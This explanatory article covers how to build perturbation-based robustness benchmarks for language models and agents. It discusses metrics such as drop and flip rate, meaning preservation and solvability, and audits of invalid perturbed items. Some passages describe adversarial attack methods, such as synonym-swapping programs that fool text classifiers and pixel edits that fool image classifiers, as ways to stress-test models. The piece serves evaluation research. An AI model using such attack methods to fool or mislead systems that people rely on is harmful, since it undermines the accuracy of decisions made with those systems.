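# Design principles for perturbation-based robustness benchmarks: realistic, meaning-preserving and varied perturbations

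## What a perturbation benchmark measures

A perturbation-based robustness benchmark measures whether an AI system keeps succeeding when small details of its test change. The builder takes a set of tasks that a model can already score on, changes each task slightly and runs the model again. The change might be a typo in a question, noise in a photograph, a cup in a new place on a robot's table, or an incomplete reply from a software tool. If the score falls, the model's success depended on a detail that should not have mattered.

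Ordinary benchmarks present each task in a single tidy form, so their scores can mislead anyone choosing a model for messier conditions. *AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested ten language models as agents, which carry out tasks over many steps by calling tools. One of its task sets, APEX-Agents, covers work from investment banking, consulting and corporate law. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the highest score of the ten on the unchanged tasks in this set, 88.0, but fell to 47.0 on the perturbed ones. DeepSeek-V4-Pro fell only from 84.0 to 80.3. *ToolRobustBench* (2026) also reports high success on clean tasks and sharp losses on perturbed ones, across 15,456 tool-calling tests. Rankings can change even when no model's score drops sharply. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) found that a single perturbation altered the ranking of six downloadable models in 63% of cases.

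Builders of these benchmarks follow three principles. They use changes that could occur in practice, preserve the meaning of the instruction, and vary the changes. Each principle supports a different step in reasoning from a score to a conclusion about the model.

### The matched pair

Suppose an office agent has access to a mailbox, a shared drive and an address book, and is told, "Email the March budget to everyone on the finance list except Dana." This is a clean item, meaning a test item before any change is made to it. Its gold answer, the answer or end state that the benchmark counts as correct, is a mailbox state in which everyone on the finance list except Dana has received the March budget, and nobody else has.

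A perturbation is a controlled change to a clean item, made to test whether the model's success depends on what was changed. Here the builder might reword the request as "Could you email everyone on the finance list, apart from Dana, the March budget?" This perturbation is meaning-preserving because a competent assistant would do the same thing for either sentence. It is also valid because the original scoring rule still marks responses correctly. Rewordings like this form one perturbation family, and typos form another.

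The clean item and its changed version make a matched pair. The mailbox, the tools and the scoring rule stay the same, and only the sentence differs. If the clean and perturbed scores came from different tasks, a gap between them might only mean that one set was harder.

Xu and colleagues built their pairs from 25 tasks in each of two benchmarks. Each perturbation changes one thing the agent reads, which can be the user's request, the written procedure, the earlier conversation or the tool descriptions. It does so by removing information, adding irrelevant information or inserting false information. Combining the four places with the three methods gives 12 families, and so 300 perturbed runs per model on each benchmark. A separate language model checks every candidate pair to confirm that nothing changed outside the chosen place, the goal is the same, at least one route to the correct result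 remains, and the task still runs. The pipeline rejects and regenerates any candidate that fails a check.

The gold answer can stay the same even when a perturbation removes important information. One of these tasks asks how much value an acquisition adds for the buyer, and the answer is $5,871.6 million. The perturbation deletes the buyer's trading multiple, which the agent needs, from notes of an earlier conversation. The multiple still appears twice in a slide deck that the agent can open, and the agent may also ask the user for it. In the run that Xu and colleagues describe, the agent did neither and reported $2,097.0 million. This counts as a failure of the agent because the task was still solvable.

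### Drop, relative drop and flip rate

Write C for the score on the clean items and P for the score on the perturbed ones, both out of 100. The simplest measure is the drop, C − P, in percentage points. The relative drop, 100(C − P)/C, expresses the same loss as a percentage of what the model could do to begin with. Xu and colleagues divide by C because a weak model has less to lose and would otherwise look robust. Three of their results on Toolathlon, a benchmark of long tasks across real software applications, show the difference:

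| Model | Clean (C) | Perturbed (P) | Drop | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 32.0 | 24.1 | 7.9 | 24.7% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 24.0 | 16.4 | 7.6 | 31.7% |
| Hunyuan-3-High | 16.0 | 8.3 | 7.7 | 48.1% |

The three models lost almost the same number of points, but Hunyuan-3-High lost nearly half of its clean score and DeepSeek-V4-Pro a quarter. Hunyuan-3-High's clean score of 16.0 means it solved four of the 25 tasks. If it had solved three, with the same perturbed score, its relative drop would be 31%; if it had solved five, the drop would be 59%. A relative drop is unreliable when the clean score is low, so readers need C and P beside it.

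Both measures also hide some changes, because a perturbation can turn wrong answers right as well as right answers wrong, and the two cancel out. Suppose that, out of N matched pairs, L go from right to wrong and G go from wrong to right. The drop is 100(L − G)/N. The flip rate, the share of items whose result changes in either direction, is 100(L + G)/N. If accuracy falls from 90% to 75% on a hundred items, L − G is 15, but L + G is still unknown. The model got only ten clean items wrong, so G is at most ten and the flip rate is between 15% and 35%.

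Wang, Sikka and colleagues (2026), in *GUI-Perturbed*, measured both quantities on a task where a model sees a screenshot of a web page and must locate the element to click. They compared 4,680 matched pairs for each visual change, across three models and several ways of prompting them. Restyling the page and shuffling its buttons together flipped 698 results, or 14.9%, and shrinking the page to 70% zoom flipped 726, or 15.5%. The flip rates were similar, but zooming out reduced accuracy more. Restyling and shuffling made 378 correct results wrong and 320 wrong results correct, a net loss of about one percentage point. Zooming out made 485 correct results wrong and 241 wrong results correct, a net loss of about five points.

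Wang and colleagues used McNemar's test to check whether such an imbalance could be due to chance. The test ignores the pairs that did not flip and compares losses with gains among the rest. If a change had no overall effect, the two would be about equal. The zoom change caused a significant drop in nine of twelve comparisons, and restyling did so in one. Restyling thus changed which items the models got right but left their overall accuracy about the same. In *perturber*, Tran (2026) saw a similar pattern with a perturbation that swaps easily confused words in school science questions. The net change was near zero on every model, although around fifty answers changed on each.

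Whether a gain should count against a model is debatable. Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues (2025) count gains in *FLUKE*, arguing that a model that succeeds only after a rewording still relies on how the text happens to be written. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026) counts only losses, over 677 pairs of school mathematics problems in which a character gets a new name or "$5" becomes "5 dollars". Counting only losses suits a user who worries about breakage, but including gains gives a fuller measure of the model's consistency.

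A third usage ignores the gold answer. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) reorders the options of multiple-choice questions and counts the questions on which the model's chosen option changes. A move from one wrong option to another therefore counts as a flip, and a model that keeps choosing the same wrong option counts as perfectly stable. The paper finds that a common remedy, combining the model's answers under an ordering and its reverse, lowers the flip rate partly by settling questions on a wrong option. It recommends publishing accuracy next to any measure of stability. Below, "flip rate" refers to changes between right and wrong answers, in both directions.

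### Flips that happen anyway

Some flips are not caused by the perturbation, because a language model can respond differently to identical input and a live website can change between visits. Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks*, ran 150 tool-calling tasks ten times each on three models with random sampling turned off. Between 0.7% and 2.7% of the tasks changed result at least once. Web agents are far less consistent. *Routing Is Least Learnable Where It Is Most Valuable* (2026) reports that rerunning one unchanged condition changed the outcome of 12.1% to 14.3% of tasks, even with a fixed random seed. In that setting, scores must differ by roughly four points before the difference can be distinguished from noise.

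A flip rate therefore needs a baseline from plain reruns. Chen and colleagues also tried four harmless edits, such as collapsing extra spaces or putting neutral labels around the request. They report that the spread of results under these edits was 11 to 58 times the spread under reruns. But the two spreads are on different scales, because the first is for single items and the second is for whole-benchmark scores. The difference is much smaller when the results are converted into flips. For Llama 3.3 70B, any two of the edited versions disagreed on 0.3% to 1.7% of results, while 2.0% of tasks changed at some point over the ten plain reruns, so there is no sign that the edits had an effect. For the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, the disagreement reached 3.5%, against 0.7% under reruns, so the edits probably did have an effect.

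Many benchmarks have no such baseline because every extra run costs money. Romanou and colleagues ran each condition once. They note that their estimate of how much results vary with wording therefore also includes chance variation, and they treat it as an upper bound.

### From a score to a verdict

Researchers build perturbation benchmarks to judge whether a model is robust or fragile in general, not just on the sentences tested. Drawing that conclusion from a score requires assumptions that the score does not establish.

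If the office agent handles the clean instruction but fails on the changed one, and a rerun gives the same result, calling the agent fragile assumes that the task stayed the same. If the new sentence asked for something else, the agent may have done exactly as it was told and lost the point because the scoring rule was out of date. This is a false alarm, a recorded failure that comes from an invalid perturbation. Preserving the instruction's meaning guards against it. *AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes the same argument for keeping every perturbed task solvable, because only then can a failure count as evidence about the agent rather than about a broken task.

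Perturbations that change an item's meaning can make a model look more fragile than it is. Suppose a model solves 90 of 100 clean items and 75 after perturbation, with 15 losses and no gains. The drop is 15 points, or 16.7% in relative terms. The builder then reads the 15 lost items and finds that the perturbation changed the meaning of six. Those six are false alarms, so only nine losses are real, and the true drop is 9 points, or 10% in relative terms. Faulty perturbations caused two-fifths of the measured drop.

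The corrected figure counts the six faulty items as solved. A stricter builder would discard those pairs, leaving 84 of 94 solved before perturbation and 75 of 94 after, a drop of 9.6 points. Reading only the failures may also miss false passes, where the perturbation changed an item's meaning but the model was marked correct for following the old instruction. An audit has to sample both passes and failures, since the share of invalid items varies widely between benchmarks.

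The realism principle requires perturbations to be of a kind that the system will meet in use, because a failure on an unchanged task matters only under that condition. In experiments by Romanou and colleagues, quotation marks and blank lines added around the prompt reshuffled model rankings the most, while split words and extra spaces around punctuation changed them much less. All of these perturbations leave the question intact, so a model that fails because of stray quotation marks does have a weakness. How much that weakness should count in a choice between models depends on how often users send such prompts, which the score does not measure.

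An agent that succeeds on every perturbed item may still not be robust. It may have used a shortcut, a simple rule that earns the score without the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. The idea comes from work on image recognition and language. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder or more realistic conditions. Shortcut learning means acquiring such rules in training.

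They demonstrate it with a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network easily classified new pictures with the same layout, but it did no better than guessing when the shapes moved to other corners, because it had learned their positions instead of their shapes. Larger networks have made a similar mistake with cows, recognising them on grass but missing them on a beach. Geirhos and colleagues therefore caution against crediting a model with a high-level ability if a shortcut would explain the result equally well.

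Perturbation is a good way to expose shortcuts in a clean benchmark, as moving the star does, but a perturbation benchmark can also contain shortcuts. If every changed item has an irrelevant sentence in the same place, a model can pass by ignoring any sentence in that place. Varied perturbations guard against this, because a rule that works for one kind of change tends to fail on another. Variety still gives weaker protection than realism and meaning preservation do. One valid, realistic and repeatable failure is enough to establish that a model is fragile to that change, whereas passes establish robustness only to the changes tested. Variety makes it more reasonable to guess that the model is robust to other changes, but it remains a guess.

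### When the answer should change

The tests described so far are invariance tests, in which the correct response is the same before and after the change. The term comes from *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020), which introduced CheckList, a method for testing language software that borrows from ordinary software testing. One of its invariance tests replaces place names in tweets to airlines, which should not affect whether a program classifies the tweet as happy or angry. Google's commercial sentiment service failed this test in 20.8% of cases.

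A program that gives the same output for every input passes every invariance test. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore pair these tests with directional expectation tests, in which the output should change in a known way. Adding "You are lame." to a tweet should not make the predicted sentiment more positive. Changing "England" to "Turkey" in one of two questions about population should stop a program from calling them duplicates. A sensitivity test is the strict form, in which the correct response itself changes. For the office agent, the builder could replace "except Dana" with "except Omar" and rewrite the gold answer to match, so that an agent that still leaves out Dana fails.

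Scoring such pairs requires two numbers. *Learning to Reason About Implicit Multimodal Harm* (2026) pairs harmful combinations of image and text with minimally edited harmless versions. It reports the share of pairs on which the model's two verdicts differ and the share on which both are correct. The difference between these shares is the share of pairs on which both verdicts are wrong. A model that calls everything harmless scores zero on both measures, although it classifies half of the individual items correctly and would pass every invariance test.

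## What has to stay the same when an instruction is changed

An invariance test depends on the builder's claim that the correct response is the same before and after the change. Builders justify this claim by one of four standards. They may require the new instruction to keep the same meaning, keep the gold answer correct, or keep the same goal, so that the imagined user still wants the same outcome. Or they may require only that the task is still solvable, meaning that an agent can work out what to do and do it with the information and tools available to it. A plain rewording meets all four standards, so the differences are easy to miss until an edit meets some and breaks others.

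### Where the four standards part

A change can keep the meaning of a text and still make the gold answer wrong. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) describes a hypothetical program that sorts passages into Modern and Early Modern English. Replacing "why" with its synonym "wherefore" keeps a passage's meaning but changes the correct label from Modern to Early Modern. The same problem would arise in any task about the wording itself, such as counting words or finding spelling mistakes.

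Whether an edit is "meaning-preserving" depends on the task. Replacing an archaic word with its modern equivalent preserves meaning if a competent reader would still answer a comprehension question the same way, but not if the task is to date the English. Fluency doesn't show whether meaning is preserved, as Morris and colleagues illustrate with Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" Changing "compare" to "compares" makes the line ungrammatical without altering its sense, whereas "winter's day" is grammatical but means something different. Their human raters did not, on average, agree that two well-known synonym-swapping programs preserved the meaning of the text they altered.

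Three small edits to the office agent's instruction, "Email the March budget to everyone on the finance list except Dana", each cause a different problem.

Swapping "budget" for "estimate" changes the meaning, since a budget is a plan and an estimate is a forecast. The gold answer is still right if the shared drive holds only one finance document for March, because a competent assistant would send it anyway. But if the drive also holds a file called "March estimate", the assistant should send that one, which makes the gold answer wrong. The builder therefore has to check the drive as well as the sentence to judge this edit.

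Deleting "except" from "Send the budget to everyone on the finance list except Dana" leaves the task solvable but changes its goal. Many readers would repair "everyone on the finance list Dana" by adding "and". An agent that does the same sends the budget to the one person the user wanted to leave out.

Removing "March" from a request for the March budget doesn't change the user's goal. If the drive holds a budget for every month, though, the instruction no longer specifies which one the user means. The gold answer is still correct, but the agent can't identify it unless it can find the month elsewhere or ask.

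| Edit | Same meaning | Same goal | Same gold answer | Still solvable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "except" becomes "apart from" | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "why" becomes "wherefore", when dating the English | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| "budget" becomes "estimate", with one March document on the drive | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "except" disappears | No | No | No | Yes |
| "March" disappears, with a budget for every month | No | Yes | Yes | Only if the agent can ask or look it up |

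Sameness of goal is the easiest of the four to assert and the hardest to check. The user in a benchmark is imaginary, so the builder can always stipulate that the user meant March, or even "except". The stipulation is fair only if the agent can discover what the user is supposed to have meant.

An instruction and its changed version can have the same gold answer by coincidence. If Dana is not on the finance list, removing "except Dana" changes the instruction but not the end state. The scoring rule is still correct, but the pair does not test whether the agent read the exception.

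### AgentNoiseBench: damage under a solvability constraint

Two agent benchmarks from 2026 put the requirement in writing, in different ways. In *AgentNoiseBench*, Wang and colleagues treat it as a constraint on a search for damaging noise, of kinds they identified in logs of real use. Let x be something the agent reads, either a user's message or a tool's reply. A language model G rewrites x according to a prompt θ. L measures how far the rewritten input lowers the performance of a strong reference agent A, such as OpenAI's o3. S equals 1 if the task is still solvable and 0 if it is not. The builders

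choose θ to maximise L(A, G(x; θ)), subject to S(G(x; θ)) = 1.

Only the prompt changes during the search. The builders then keep the most damaging prompt unchanged and use it to perturb the tasks for every model they test. Accuracy fell by 20.8% on average.

The surest way to lower an agent's score is to make its task impossible or change the right answer, so a search for the most damaging edits will tend to select any broken items that S lets through. Checking errors that would be tolerable among randomly chosen edits can therefore become common. Wang and colleagues do not describe how they compute S. They state separately that the noise leaves each task's objectives unchanged, but the formula requires only that the task be solvable, and the instruction without "except" would meet that requirement.

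Two of their five kinds of user noise, as defined, might not leave a single right answer. "Ambiguous" instructions are underspecified or lack explicit constraints, and "inconsistent" instructions conflict with each other over a conversation. If a request is truly open between two outcomes, it has no single correct response. The same is true of a request for a thing and its opposite, unless a rule settles the conflict (such as following the latest message) or the agent can ask.

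The published examples are much milder than the definitions. In the original instruction, a traveller with a flight reservation asks exactly how many suitcases it allows. In the ambiguous version, the traveller drops the word "exactly" and does not mention the reservation. In the inconsistent version, the traveller wonders whether the number is one or three and asks the agent to confirm, which expresses uncertainty but does not give contradictory orders. According to the airline's record, the answer to both versions is one, and the goal and the gold answer are unchanged.

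It is unclear whether the other items are as mild. Wang and colleagues report that contradiction was the most destructive kind of user noise, which they attribute to agents struggling to infer one intent from logically incompatible instructions. If the instructions are incompatible, there may be no single intent to infer, and some of the recorded failures would be false alarms. Whether contradiction did more damage than ambiguity also depended on the task. On in-store service tasks, GPT-5.2 fell from 65.0 to 45.0 with contradictory instructions and to 47.9 with ambiguous ones. On retail tasks, it fell from 73.2 to 59.1 with contradiction and to 55.2 with ambiguity, and ambiguity did more damage than contradiction there for every model listed.

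False tool replies raise the same problem. In one example, the booking tool reports a first-class ticket with three suitcases, but the true record shows economy and one suitcase. An agent that answers "three" fails, which is fair only if a second call or another tool would have exposed the error. Wang and colleagues found tool noise more damaging than user noise. They suggest that an agent can repair clumsy wording from general knowledge, whereas tool outputs are its only objective basis for judging the state of a task. Taken literally, this explanation undermines the claim that the tasks are solvable, because no agent can reach the gold answer if its only source is false.

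The benchmark also has a stricter score, which multiplies the final result (1 or 0) by a validity mark of 1 or 0 for each step. If the noise causes even one invalid step, a successful run scores zero, even if the agent notices the mistake and corrects it.

### AgentPerturb: a checklist and a way back

Xu and colleagues state more of the requirement as explicit rules. Their benchmark, AgentPerturb, removes, adds or falsifies information in one of the four things the agent reads. In a coding task, it might remove an error report needed for a diagnosis from the conversation, or add an obsolete review process to the procedure alongside the current one. It might also change a tool's name in the tool descriptions to "search-code" when the name on the server is "search_code".

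The language model that verifies each candidate must reject any edit that makes a different answer correct. Numbers, dates, names and output requirements must keep their values. The model then checks whether the task can still be solved, using a criterion that depends on the type of change. After a removal, the agent must be able to recover the missing fact from what remains or by asking the user. After an addition, every fact the solution needs must still be there. After a falsification, the agent must be able to detect or repair the error within the task. This last condition would decide whether the false suitcase record is a fair test.

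For removals, the builders attach a recovery annotation, which requires the agent to ask for the missing information before a simulated user supplies it. The acquisition task described earlier shows why the agent needs a way to get that information. The value added is (X − Y) × Z, where X is the buyer's trading multiple, Y is the multiple paid for the target company and Z is the target's yearly earnings. With X = 17.1, Y = 4.5 and Z = $466 million, the result is $5,871.6 million. Without X, the agent cannot calculate the value added, although the goal is unchanged.

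Finding X in the slide deck is as legitimate as asking for it, so a sound scoring rule has to accept both. For the other two types of change, the original benchmark's scoring applies without modification. It checks only the final answer or end state, so an agent that recovers from a mistake gets full credit.

Xu and colleagues do not always follow their own checklist. One of their examples of an incorrect user request changes the destination of a code change from the "main" branch to the "release" branch, which are separate versions of the same program. A competent engineer given that request would use the release branch, so the edit changes the goal and the verifier should reject it. The example is probably not typical of the test items, because the prompt that generates errors in user requests specifies typos, odd capitalisation and natural self-corrections.

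A legal task shows that a perturbation can introduce false information without changing the correct answer. The agent had to decide whether a company's published profit guidance required an additional Form 8-K, which US companies file to report major events. The perturbation altered notes from an earlier conversation so that they pointed to an internal policy note instead of earlier filings and precedent. The law was the same, and the documents that settled the question were still available. The agent read a draft memo from the company's lawyers, never opened the final one, and gave the wrong answer.

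All ten models lost ground on both of the benchmark's task sets:

| Model | APEX-Agents, clean to perturbed | Relative drop | Toolathlon, clean to perturbed | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 85.5 to 80.6 | 5.7% | 34.0 to 29.7 | 12.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 81.0 to 68.2 | 15.8% | 32.0 to 28.3 | 11.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84.0 to 80.3 | 4.4% | 32.0 to 24.1 | 24.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 88.0 to 47.0 | 46.6% | 28.0 to 21.4 | 23.6% |
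| Kimi-K3 | 40.0 to 39.0 | 2.5% | 32.0 to 23.0 | 28.1% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 68.0 to 58.4 | 14.1% | 24.0 to 16.4 | 31.7% |
| Hunyuan-3-High | 64.0 to 54.1 | 15.5% | 16.0 to 8.3 | 48.1% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 64.0 to 36.4 | 43.1% | 12.0 to 7.1 | 40.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 72.0 to 52.3 | 27.4% | 16.0 to 7.1 | 55.6% |
| GLM-5.1 | 56.0 to 33.3 | 40.5% | 24.0 to 18.7 | 22.1% |

Xu and colleagues also broke the losses down by kind of change for the five models with complete results. On APEX-Agents, several kinds of change contributed to the losses, but on Toolathlon, removing information from the user's request did far more harm than any other change. With this change, more than with the others, whether the task can be solved depends on the agent asking a question, so part of the measured fragility may be a failure to ask. In an audit of 30 failures by DeepSeek-V4-Flash across both task sets, the agent's reasoning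 showed no sign in 27 cases that it had noticed a problem, which is consistent with this explanation.

### A small change is not always a safe one

Small edits still need these checks, because the size of an edit is a poor guide to its effects. When Xu and colleagues altered the tools available to Hunyuan-3-High, the smallest kind of edit, rewriting a tool's description, lowered success by 21.1 points. Removing a whole tool lowered it by 5.3 points, and adding a fake one by 4.3. The comparison is rough because each group had only about twenty cases, on different tasks.

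The size of an alteration is an equally poor guide to whether the right answer has changed. To find adversarial examples for image classifiers, which are inputs altered on purpose to cause a mistake, researchers have long capped the size of the alteration and assumed that the correct label stays the same under the cap. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, studied images for which this assumption fails.

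In an invariance-based adversarial example, the alteration changes what the image shows, but the classifier sticks to its old answer. Let f(x) be the classifier's label for an image x that it gets right, and O(x) the label that people give. A changed image x′, which people must still recognise as one of the classes, qualifies if

f(x′) = f(x), O(x′) ≠ O(x) and ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε,

where ‖x′ − x‖ is the size of the change and ε is the cap. In one of their images, changing 20 pixels turns a handwritten 3 into a 5.

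Tramèr and colleagues made such images automatically. For each digit, their program found the most similar image of a different digit, after small shifts and rotations, and copied over part of the difference. Forty people labelled the results, and a change counted as a success if at least 70% of them agreed on a new digit. When the program kept the number of changed pixels low, 55 of 100 images succeeded. When it capped the change to any pixel at 0.4, on a scale from 0 to 1, 37 of 100 did. One of the researchers also edited images by hand under the same cap, and 88% of those succeeded.

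They then tested a classifier that had a mathematical proof of robustness. For at least 87% of test digits, it was guaranteed to keep the original, correct label under any change within the 0.4 cap. On the 100 automatically altered images, it gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with the human labels only 63% of the time. On the hand-made images, it agreed with the human labels 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but a benchmark that kept the original labels would report 96% accuracy on the automatically altered images when the true figure is 63%.

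Lowering the cap does not solve the problem, because some harmless changes are larger than some harmful ones. Tramèr and colleagues show a photograph in which a pineapple replaces a goldfinch, and another in which faint noise covers the whole picture. The two changes are the same size by a standard measure of distance.

A better measure of distance is hard to build. Building one that always placed images with the same label closer together than images with different labels would be as hard as solving the classification task, because anyone could then label a new image by copying the label of the nearest labelled one.

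That argument applies to text as well as images. Deleting "except" removes only one word but can put Dana back on the recipient list. Rewording the instruction as "Could you email everyone on the finance list, apart from Dana, the March budget?" rearranges most of the sentence without changing anything that matters. A count of edited words would wrongly rank the rewording as the more serious change.

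### When an added clause counts as irrelevant

Adding text to an instruction can change how it is read, even though every original word stays in place, depending on what the added words suggest. A well-known and disputed test of this is GSM-NoOp, part of the benchmark in *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024). It uses problems based on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and adds clauses that seem relevant but should not affect the answer.

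In an example from Mirzadeh and colleagues, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The question is how many kiwis he has. The correct answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five smaller ones and answered 185. Every model tested lost accuracy when irrelevant details like this were added, the worst by more than 65%. The researchers concluded that the models were matching patterns from their training data and turning statements into operations without understanding them. For instance, models often treated the word "discount" as a cue to multiply, whatever the context.

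Within days, a blog post, *The grice that damned LLMs* (2024), raised an objection based on the philosopher Paul Grice's argument that listeners expect speakers to mention only what is relevant. Someone who mentions five small kiwis in conversation seems to imply that they matter, perhaps because they are too small to count. On this view, people learn at school to expect misleading details in arithmetic problems, and a model that subtracts the five has read the question as ordinary conversation. By the four standards, the clause may have changed the goal from counting all the kiwis to counting the full-sized ones. When the blogger told ChatGPT that the question came from a test that might include irrelevant details meant to mislead, it answered 190.

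A single conversation is weak evidence, and the warning nearly reveals the trick. In the original experiments, Mirzadeh and colleagues placed eight solved problems before the question, each with its own irrelevant clause and a solution that ignored it. If a model had merely misunderstood what kind of question it faced, these examples should have corrected the misunderstanding. Llama 3 8B did no better with them, and Phi-3, a small model from Microsoft, did slightly worse. These results are evidence against a simple misunderstanding in small models from 2024, but only weak evidence about stronger ones.

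*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) describes a March 2026 rerun of the GSM-NoOp test with Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o. GPT-4o's accuracy had fallen from 94.9% to 63.0% in the original test. The GSM-NoOp questions were never public, so Opus 4.6 wrote new clauses, 945 of them usable. With all 945, accuracy fell about as much as in 2024. GPT-5.5 then classified each clause as truly irrelevant, ambiguous or relevant, and judged only 117 (12.4%) truly irrelevant. On those, the three models lost between zero and two percentage points, which could be chance. The rerun used the 2024 version of GPT-4o, so the choice of clauses can explain why its large drop disappeared, but progress in AI cannot.

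Some of the rejected clauses were plainly invalid. In one, three of a basketball player's baskets were later confirmed as two-pointers instead of three-pointers. That changes the points total, so a model that correctly adjusts its sum will not match the gold answer.

The audit may also have been too strict. It rejected a clause giving an item's sale price last month, which a careful reader would ignore, but kept one about unpaid days off in an earlier month, which is irrelevant for much the same reason. Claude Opus, as a second auditor, kept 36% of the clauses, and its verdicts agreed with the first auditor's only modestly beyond chance. The drop disappeared under either auditor, but both are language models. If such models share a tendency to treat stray details as relevant, the auditors will reject the clauses that mislead other models, and the remaining ones will look easy. The stricter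 set is also small. One more wrong answer among 117 lowers the score by 0.9 points, so the result is good evidence against a drop of thirty points but not against one of two or three.

Neither side reports how people answer these questions, which is the evidence most needed to settle the dispute. If nearly everyone answers 190 to the kiwi problem, the clause is valid, whatever it might imply in conversation. If a fifth of readers answer 185, the item has no single gold answer, and the builder should reword the question to ask for kiwis of any size.

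A benchmark builder who changes the numbers in a problem has to match their size as well as recalculate the answer, because otherwise a drop in accuracy may only show that the arithmetic got harder. In the main part of GSM-Symbolic, Mirzadeh and colleagues changed the names and numbers in each problem and recalculated the gold answer, so every item was solvable and correctly scored. They reported that accuracy fell when the numbers changed, and that they had kept the new numbers close to the original range. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) reanalysed the effect and found it statistically significant for only 8 of 20 models. The new numbers also tended to be larger than the originals, which explained some or all of the decline in several cases.

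## How often perturbations change the meaning, and how builders check

Estimates of the share of perturbed test items that are faulty range from 0.2% to about 90%. Some of this variation comes from the perturbations themselves, since swapping words for supposed synonyms does more damage than inserting typos, but much of it comes from differences in what the auditors counted.

### Audits of word-swapping programs

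Morris and colleagues audited TextFooler and GeneticAttack, two programs that replace words with supposed synonyms until a text classifier changes its answer. For each combination of program and dataset, they drew 100 examples that had fooled the classifier and showed each one, beside its original, to ten paid raters. The raters scored how much they agreed that the changes preserved the original meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The researchers proposed an average of 4 as the pass mark, but TextFooler averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack 2.70.

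One film review said its makers "deliver a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride". In TextFooler's version, they deliver "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", and the classifier's prediction changed from positive to negative. That counts as a failure if the original label is kept, but many readers would also call the new sentence negative. In another review, "Great character interaction" became "Gargantuan character interaction", which is odd but harder to call negative.

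TextFooler does check its swaps. It uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words or sentences, arranged so that texts with similar uses get similar lists. Cosine similarity compares two such lists and equals 1 when they point in the same direction. TextFooler accepted a word swap at a similarity of 0.5. Morris and colleagues asked people which swaps kept the meaning, and on that basis raised the threshold to 0.9 for words and set one of 0.98 for whole sentences. They also added a grammar checker. With these limits, the program rarely managed to fool the classifier, a version of Google's 2018 model BERT:

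| Dataset | Success before | Success after | Meaning score before | Meaning score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 85.0% | 13.9% | 3.41 | 4.06 |
| Yelp reviews | 93.2% | 5.3% | 3.05 | 3.94 |
| Short film reviews | 86.6% | 10.6% | 3.37 | 4.18 |
| SNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 94.5% | 7.2% | – | – |
| MNLI (the same, with more varied texts) | 95.1% | 14.8% | – | – |

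Loose limits had also distorted the comparison between the two programs, because TextFooler's apparent advantage came from accepting worse synonyms. TextFooler's inventors had reported that it succeeded more often than GeneticAttack. When Morris and colleagues ran both search methods under the same limits, GeneticAttack's had a slightly higher success rate, at 12.0% against 10.6% under the strict limits and 95.0% against 91.1% under the loose ones.

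Similarity ratings do not establish whether a perturbation changed the gold answer. In *AEON*, Huang, He and colleagues (2022) used four word-level methods on five datasets to make 8,000 test items, and the models failed 3,262 of them. They sampled 500 of these failures and had three people do the original task on each changed text to check whether the answer had changed. In 44% of the sample, the majority label differed from the one the method had carried over, so the recorded failure was a false alarm.

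Raters in the same study found that 71% of the sampled items did not preserve the meaning. At least 27% therefore changed the meaning without changing the label. In an invented example from Huang and colleagues, replacing "at home" with "at cinema" in a film review does not change the reviewer's mood, but it would change the answer to a question about whether the reviewer went out.

### Percentages of what?

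Invalid items made up 44% of the failures, but probably a smaller share of all 8,000 items. They are overrepresented among failures because a model that reads them correctly is marked wrong.

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 perturbed items, of which 100 are invalid. A model is marked wrong on 90 of the invalid items and on 90 of the 900 valid ones. Only a tenth of the items are faulty, but half of the recorded failures are false alarms. In general, if a share q of the items is invalid, and the model is marked wrong on a fraction a of the invalid items and b of the valid ones, then

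share of failures that are false alarms = qa / (qa + (1 − q)b).

A better model has a smaller b. If the model in the example improves until it fails only 45 of the valid items, false alarms make up two-thirds of its failures, even though the benchmark is unchanged. An error rate that was tolerable for weak models can therefore account for most of a strong model's failures.

The highest figure in the literature, around 90%, needs a similar correction. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial GLUE*, applied 14 attack methods to five standard language tasks and discarded about 90% of the examples that the automatic methods produced. They summarize this by saying that around 90% changed the meaning or misled human annotators, but their breakdown of the filtering does not support that claim.

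An automatic filter first removed 60% to 80% of the examples. It dropped those that fooled one model but not two others, and word-level examples that altered more than 15% of the words. Failing either test doesn't show that an example's meaning changed. Five annotators then labelled each remaining example, which was kept only if at least four of them agreed and the majority label matched the original. Of these examples, 30% to 40% failed for lack of agreement and another 20% to 30% because the annotators settled on a different label, so the annotators rejected 50% to 70% of what they saw. They agreed that the label had changed for only about 4 to 12 of every 100 examples generated.

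Typos confused annotators the least. On film reviews, agreement among annotators before filtering was 0.50 for a program that misspells important words and between 0.20 and 0.24 for the other word-level methods, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement.

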